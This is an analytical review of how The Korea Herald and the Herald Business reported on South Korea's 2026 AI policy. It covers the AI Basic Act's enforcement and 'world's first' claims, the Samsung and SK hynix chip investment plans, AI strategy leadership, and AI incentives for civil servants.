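Jie wrote that the ministry issues fines "only if those orders are ignored", which is true of only some duties. Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won on three grounds: ignoring an order, failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, and failing to appoint a required representative in Korea. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the last two can lead straight to a fine, while a missing label on AI output or a missing risk plan for high-impact AI leads first to a corrective order.

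Neither of Jie's January articles mentions the advance notice, although it applies to every generative AI product unless an exception covers it. A company can easily comply with a line in the terms of use or on the screen, and can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious. The Aju Press report from the same day named both of the direct grounds for a fine.

The other omission matters most to the Herald's foreign readers, because only companies without an address or office in Korea need a representative. The duty applies to a company that meets any one of these conditions:

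- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year
- an earlier fine for ignoring an order under the Act

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, recommended dropping the revenue and user thresholds so that oversight would depend on risk and treat foreign and Korean firms alike.

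For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of a year's sales. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, according to a summary by Cooley, an American law firm, and a suspension could cost the company far more. Jie mentioned corrective orders but not suspension, so her description of enforcement as "intentionally light" fits the fines better than the orders.

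Her statement that the law has no criminal penalties is right for the duties of AI companies, for which Shin & Kim list only orders and administrative fines. It may be too broad for the Act as a whole, because the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists an Article 42 on "penalty provisions", separate from the article on administrative fines. The article before it treats certain people as public officials for the purpose of penalties, which suggests that Article 42 mainly covers people who carry out work under the law.

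Jie reported that the ministry would conduct no investigations during the grace period. The ministry kept an exception for serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The law's duties still apply during the grace period. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises American companies to check whether they comply before they launch.

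### "World's first"

Jie called Korea's law the "world's first comprehensive" AI law, then acknowledged a few paragraphs later that the EU had adopted one in 2024, before Korea did. Choi (2025), apparently the AI law expert she quoted, was more careful in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, calling Korea the second in the world to enact such a law, after the EU.

Korea has a better claim to be the first to put a whole AI law into force. The EU is phasing its rules in, and in January 2026 most of its duties for high-risk AI hadn't started. They were due that August, and the European Commission had proposed a delay of up to 16 months. Jie treated a 2027 start as settled. Park, a critic of the Korean law, also calls it the earliest fully implemented law of its kind. MLex's *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* describes the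 EU's law as fully implemented when it wasn't yet.

Jie also called the Act the first attempt by any country to regulate and promote AI in a single framework. Peru may have done so earlier, since it passed a law to promote AI in 2023 and Park counts it among the countries with general AI regulation. Peru's detailed rules took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as Korea's.

The claim about frontier AI is weaker. Jie called Korea the first country to set safety requirements for the most advanced systems, and officials called this a world first. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, have applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before Korea's. "First country" is technically true only because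 neither the EU nor California is a country. The ministry knew about both laws and cited their thresholds, 10^25 for the EU and 10^26 for California, as comparisons for its own in a footnote to its November press release.

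## How does it cover companies, chips and government AI plans?

Between late June and December 2026, The Korea Herald and the Herald Business covered the government's AI plans mostly by reporting what officials announced. The best article, on AI in the civil service, also explained what was holding the plan back. The weakest, a Herald Business report on an enormous chip investment, didn't mention that nobody had said when the main plants would be built.

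### The chip plans of 29 June 2026

An AI model's parameters are stored in memory, and the processor has to read them again for each piece of text the model produces. A fast processor can spend much of its time waiting for data. AI data centres therefore buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor. An HBM chip also contains a logic die, which coordinates the flow of data and corrects errors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

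Demand for memory chips has exceeded what existing plants can supply, according to Quartz (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung's preliminary operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 was 89.4 trillion won (about $58 billion), roughly 19 times the figure a year earlier. In the first quarter, the chip division earned 53.7 trillion won of the company's 57.2 trillion won operating profit.

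On 29 June, Samsung and SK hynix said they would spend a combined 800 trillion won ($518 billion) on a new chipmaking hub in the south-west, as Kim (2026), in *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, reported for the Associated Press. Each company is to build two memory plants there. The hub is only part of what they announced that day. Argus Media's *S Korea's Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026) breaks the sums down as follows:

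| Company | Purpose | Trillion won | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Chip clusters, including Pyeongtaek and Yongin | 2,030 | None |
| Samsung | South-west | 425 | None |
| Samsung | Other projects | 200 | None |
| SK hynix | Yongin | 600 | Fourth plant by 2033 |
| SK hynix | Cheongju | 100 | None |
| SK hynix | South-west | 400 | None |
| SK hynix | AI data centre of 15 gigawatts | 1,000 | 2035 |

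Argus Media's figures for Samsung add up to 2,655 trillion won, but a list of facts on the website of WDEZ, an American radio station, cites a regulatory filing in which Samsung gave a total of 2,450 trillion won for 2026 to 2040. The two totals probably cover different things.

Korea Herald articles on these plans are hard to find, although a Seoul daily almost certainly covered them. An English report from the Herald Business, *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026), is easier to find. It is a software translation of a Korean article, so it doesn't show how The Korea Herald's own reporters handled the story, but it is an example of what foreign readers may get under the Herald name.

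Bae gave dates for several parts of the programme. The government wants to finish existing hubs such as Yongin up to 12 years early and complete data centres in two phases, by 2029 and 2035. Bae gave no date for the four south-western plants and didn't comment on the lack of one. Those plants account for more than half of the 1,500 trillion won in the headline.

The Korea Times focused its story on the missing timeline. Its reporter Nam Hyun-woo wrote that the two companies had left themselves room to adjust spending until the long-term outlook for memory chips was clearer. Samsung's chairman named Gwangju only as a candidate site, which Bae also reported, and SK's chairman spoke of the region as a whole. Both chairmen were standing beside President Lee Jae Myung, who had been urging them to invest there.

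At its record second-quarter rate of profit, Samsung would earn its 400 trillion won share of the hub in about four and a half quarters, but at the rate of a year earlier it would need around 21 years. With profits that swing this much, Samsung has good reason not to commit to a date, and readers can reasonably treat the 800 trillion won as an intention.

Bae also described the plan as a "sweeping redraw" of South Korea's industrial map, with Gwangju at its centre. The plan looks less sweeping because Samsung and SK hynix assigned about 2,630 trillion won to Yongin, Pyeongtaek and related clusters, mostly in Greater Seoul, and 825 trillion to the south-west. Bae called the 800 trillion won the largest private-sector investment in Korean history, but Samsung alone announced more than twice as much for its existing clusters on the same day.

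The account of the data centres is misleading about who pays for them. Bae wrote that "the government will invest about 550 trillion won" through 2029, in partnership with SK, GS and Naver. Bae put the annual state budget at about 728 trillion won, so the government would have to spend more than a fifth of it on data centres every year. SK hynix plans a 15-gigawatt data centre, which would account for most of the national target of 18.4 gigawatts. This suggests that most of the money is private.

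The English version twice puts the announcement on Sunday, but 29 June was a Monday. Korean newspapers usually give the day of the month rather than the day of the week, so the translation software most likely added "Sunday". The mistake is harmless, but checking the translation against a calendar would have caught it.

Bae quoted only an unnamed government official, who promised to "mobilize all national capabilities", and included no analyst or local resident. The report went online at 5:17 p.m. on the day of the announcement, which partly explains the limited sourcing. Bae could still have asked what the region would have to provide. Gwangju and South Jeolla Province will contribute up to 20 trillion won, according to SiliconANGLE. Bae covered the electricity supply but not water. Tom's Hardware later reported that the four plants would need around 430,000 cubic metres of water a day,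 or some 157 million a year. Government projections put the local Yeongsan river basin about 219 million cubic metres a year short by 2030, not counting the plants' use.

The article should also have mentioned that the paper's owner, Jungheung, is a builder based in Gwangju. The plan would bring chip plants to the city, and Bae reported that the government also wants new "enterprise-type advanced cities" with more housing, so the story is closely related to Jungheung's business. Many Korean readers will know who owns the paper, but a foreign reader probably won't. There is no evidence that Jungheung influenced the report.

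### The new head of AI strategy

On 31 August Ha Jung-woo gave his first briefing as standing vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy. Jie reported in *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* that Ha wanted to move from setting strategy to "producing results that people can actually feel". His priorities were to pool national resources so that Korea becomes one of the world's top three AI powers, to speed up the use of AI in industry and the public sector, and to widen public access under the "AI for All" programme.

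This closely matches the official message. *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집* (안, 2026) reports that Ha's inaugural address the same day listed the same three priorities in the same order. Ha also promised to check personally whether the government's AI action plan, the June megaprojects and seven further projects lead to real business, investment and growth. 안 reports no dates or targets for that promise, so the "execution" that Jie's headline emphasized was still a statement of intent.

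Jie added a useful explanation from the briefing of who does what. The presidential office will handle long-term planning and monitor whether policies are carried out, while the council coordinates with the ministries. Ha was the presidential office's senior secretary for AI policy before he took over the council. Before entering government, he ran an AI research centre at Naver, which is part of the data-centre project whose progress he has promised to check.

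The Korea Times emphasized different remarks from Ha that day. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) led with his warning that foreign governments could cut off access to the most advanced AI models at any time. Ha cited an American export control in June on Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. He also wanted a review of the national foundation model project, the state's effort to build large Korean AI models, to see whether it still served its purpose and could narrow the gap with the leading models.

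Nam's angle is more useful to a foreign reader. Almost any new official will promise results, but it is news when the head of AI strategy questions whether a flagship state project still makes sense. The warning about export controls also explains why Korea spends public money on its own models when better foreign ones are available to buy.

### Rewards for civil servants

A week later the Herald published a stronger report on a government plan. In *Korea offers incentives to expand AI across government*, Yoon (2026) described how the interior ministry would give cash and points towards promotion to civil servants who use AI. The ministry presented the measures to the Cabinet on 8 September. They support a target of 20,000 "AI Champions" by 2030, in-house specialists who can use AI to solve administrative problems. That is about 2 percent of staff at administrative bodies and public institutions.

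Much of the plan concerns the AI Government Lab, a platform that opened in July. Civil servants can build prototypes there with public data and AI coding tools, including by describing in ordinary language what a program should do. By early September, 2,073 public employees had registered as developers and entered 770 projects, 376 of which other agencies could use.

These numbers measure activity, but not whether any of the 376 tools saved time or made mistakes. Yoon also reported that the ministry admitted much of the work depended on the initiative and skill of individual employees, because few agencies gave them a proper place to develop software or paid for AI tools. In a ministry survey, 68 percent named poor infrastructure and the lack of subscriptions to coding tools as major obstacles. That result helps the ministry argue for expanding the lab, but the complaint is plausible.

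The ministry's official title for the plan translates roughly as a plan to promote and spread direct development by civil servants using AI, according to 남 (2026), in *현장 공무원이 AI 혁신 주도"…행안부, 'AI 챔피언' 2만명 육성 지원*. The Herald's headline put the incentives first, which is easier to understand and fair to the contents. Korean headlines emphasized the large numbers. 김 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 개발 공무원' 2만명 키운다…AI 정부 실험실 30배 확대*, announced 20,000 AI-developing civil servants and a lab thirty times larger. In the Herald Business, 이 (2026), in *AI 챔피언 2만명 양성, 'AI 정부 실험실' 동시 이용 규모 6000명으로 확대*, also led with the 20,000 and gave the lab's new capacity as 6,000 simultaneous users, up from about 200.

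All four articles appeared within 45 minutes of one another, so the reporters probably worked from the same ministry material. Yoon handled the most eye-catching number, 20,000, better than the Korean headlines did. She called it an "existing goal", so Herald readers could tell that the rewards, not the target, were new.

In October, 김 (2026), in *[단독] 정부 AI 챔피언 267명 키웠는데…10명 중 4명은 '일반 업무'*, reported in the Segye Ilbo that only 267 officials had earned the AI Champion certificate in 2025, citing figures the interior ministry had given to a ruling-party lawmaker. To meet the government's target of 20,000 by the end of 2030, the ministry would have to certify nearly 4,000 a year, about fifteen times as many.

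The Segye Ilbo's main complaint was that four in ten of the 267 had general duties, outside AI, data or IT, and that the ministry had no guidelines for placing them. But if an AI Champion is someone who uses AI to solve problems in public administration, an official who handles permits or benefits could be a better choice than another IT specialist. The lack of guidelines is harder to defend, because the government doesn't seem to have decided which kind of official it wants.

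The Herald returned to AI in the civil service on 19 November. Lee (2026), in *AI will put premium on human judgment in Korea's civil service*, reported that the personnel minister expects AI to take over routine tasks and leave officials with more decisions that need independent judgment. The headline properly attributes this prediction to the minister.

### Rights and safety

Kumar reports in the Herald that the EU Delegation, the Canadian Embassy and an AI policy programme at Seoul National University organised a conference on AI and human rights in Seoul on 4 December. Officials called for stronger oversight, clearer accountability and effective remedies for people harmed by AI. They spoke individually, although the headline, *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era*, suggests a joint statement by two governments.

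Shin Hee-sun, the South Korean speaker in Kumar's report, is a deputy director-general at the foreign ministry who handles international organisations and nuclear affairs. The foreign ministry doesn't enforce the AI Basic Act, so Shin's warnings are weak evidence that the government plans to tighten its own rules. The call for remedies is the most interesting part for Korea because the AI Basic Act offers victims no remedies. A reporter could usefully ask the science ministry about this.

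Kumar took the photograph that ran with the article, so the Herald evidently had someone present. Through its diplomatic page, the paper reaches ambassadors and foreign ministry officials whom a business reporter would seldom meet. The EU ambassador, Ugo Astuto, argued that regulation should protect fundamental rights without stifling innovation, and that AI's cross-border effects call for international coordination.

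Two Korean companies, Samsung and Naver, were among the sixteen that made voluntary safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Both are also part of the June megaprojects. Bae's Herald report on those projects covers their investments but not their safety commitments, although an announcement of that size was a good occasion to ask how the companies were keeping them.
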